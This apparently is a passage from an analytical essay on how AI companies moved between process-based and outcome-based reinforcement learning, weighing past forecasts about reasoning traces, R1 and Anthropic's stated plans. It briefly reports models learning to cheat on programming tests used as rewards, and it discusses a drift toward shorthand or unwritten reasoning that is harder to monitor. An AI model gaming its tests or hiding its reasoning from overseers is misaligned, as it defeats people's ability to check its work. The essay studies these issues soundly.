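The commenter expected each kind to be more capable than the one before it, and predicted that companies would move down the list while finding reasons to think everything was fine. Companies were already training models to write long traces when the comment appeared, so that part was easy to predict. The terse and broken English in some of o3's traces is a small sign of a move towards shorthand. The forecast would have much stronger support if a leading company adopted unwritten reasoning for its main models. It would count against the forecast if a company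 rejected unwritten reasoning despite a clear gain in performance.

A month later, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* expressed disappointment for a different reason. The hope had been that companies would train models through pure language modelling and use reinforcement learning only for purposes such as helpfulness, without greatly increasing what the models could do. On this view, R1 would have been worrying even if DeepSeek had rewarded every valid step, so people who thought companies had gone too far disagreed about which training methods were acceptable.

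One insider recalls that only about five to ten of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind favoured process-based reinforcement learning for safety reasons, and that many at OpenAI preferred outcome rewards because they wanted to avoid putting pressure on the reasoning trace. The same person had never objected to rewarding answers on short tasks that a program could check, and cared much more about long tasks whose results are hard to judge. These are one person's memories, but they suggest it is too simple to say that safety researchers recommended process supervision and the companies abandoned it.

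Anthropic published the clearest endorsement of process-oriented learning, but its later position is difficult to establish. The statement was still on its website in August 2026, with no note about whether the company still agreed with it. Anthropic had meanwhile trained models in coding environments that rewarded them for passing tests. This change is consistent with the statement, which presented the company's plans as short-term bets, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic changed its approach.

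### Three cases and the benefit of hindsight

Human-feedback training, process supervision and the policy on reasoning traces are only three cases, and they aren't independent, because they involve a few companies and many of the same people. Even three independent successes would be weak evidence for the rule that labs adopt safety methods only when they also benefit from them, since a rule that was right only half the time would fit all three cases one time in eight. The policy on traces also fits the rule badly.

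The forecasts are also hard to score because they include no probabilities. "Could increase adoption" is compatible with any result, and so is a tax that "might be zero or negative". If someone had forecast in 2023 a 30% chance that a leading company would train its best model mainly on step rewards, later readers could have checked that forecast, but only if companies disclosed how they trained their models.

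The 2022 advice from Uesato and colleagues, to reward outcomes only where a measure of success is reliable and complete, was a better guide than any of these forecasts. DeepSeek's later choices for mathematics followed it closely. But companies also rewarded models for passing programming tests that were neither reliable nor complete, and models learned to cheat on them. Uesato and colleagues anticipated where answer checking would work well, but not that companies would use automatic checks well beyond those cases.

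The shift to answer checking was harder to foresee than it now seems. DeepSeek was better placed than almost anyone to see it coming, yet it was still calling for better process reward models eleven months before it released R1.
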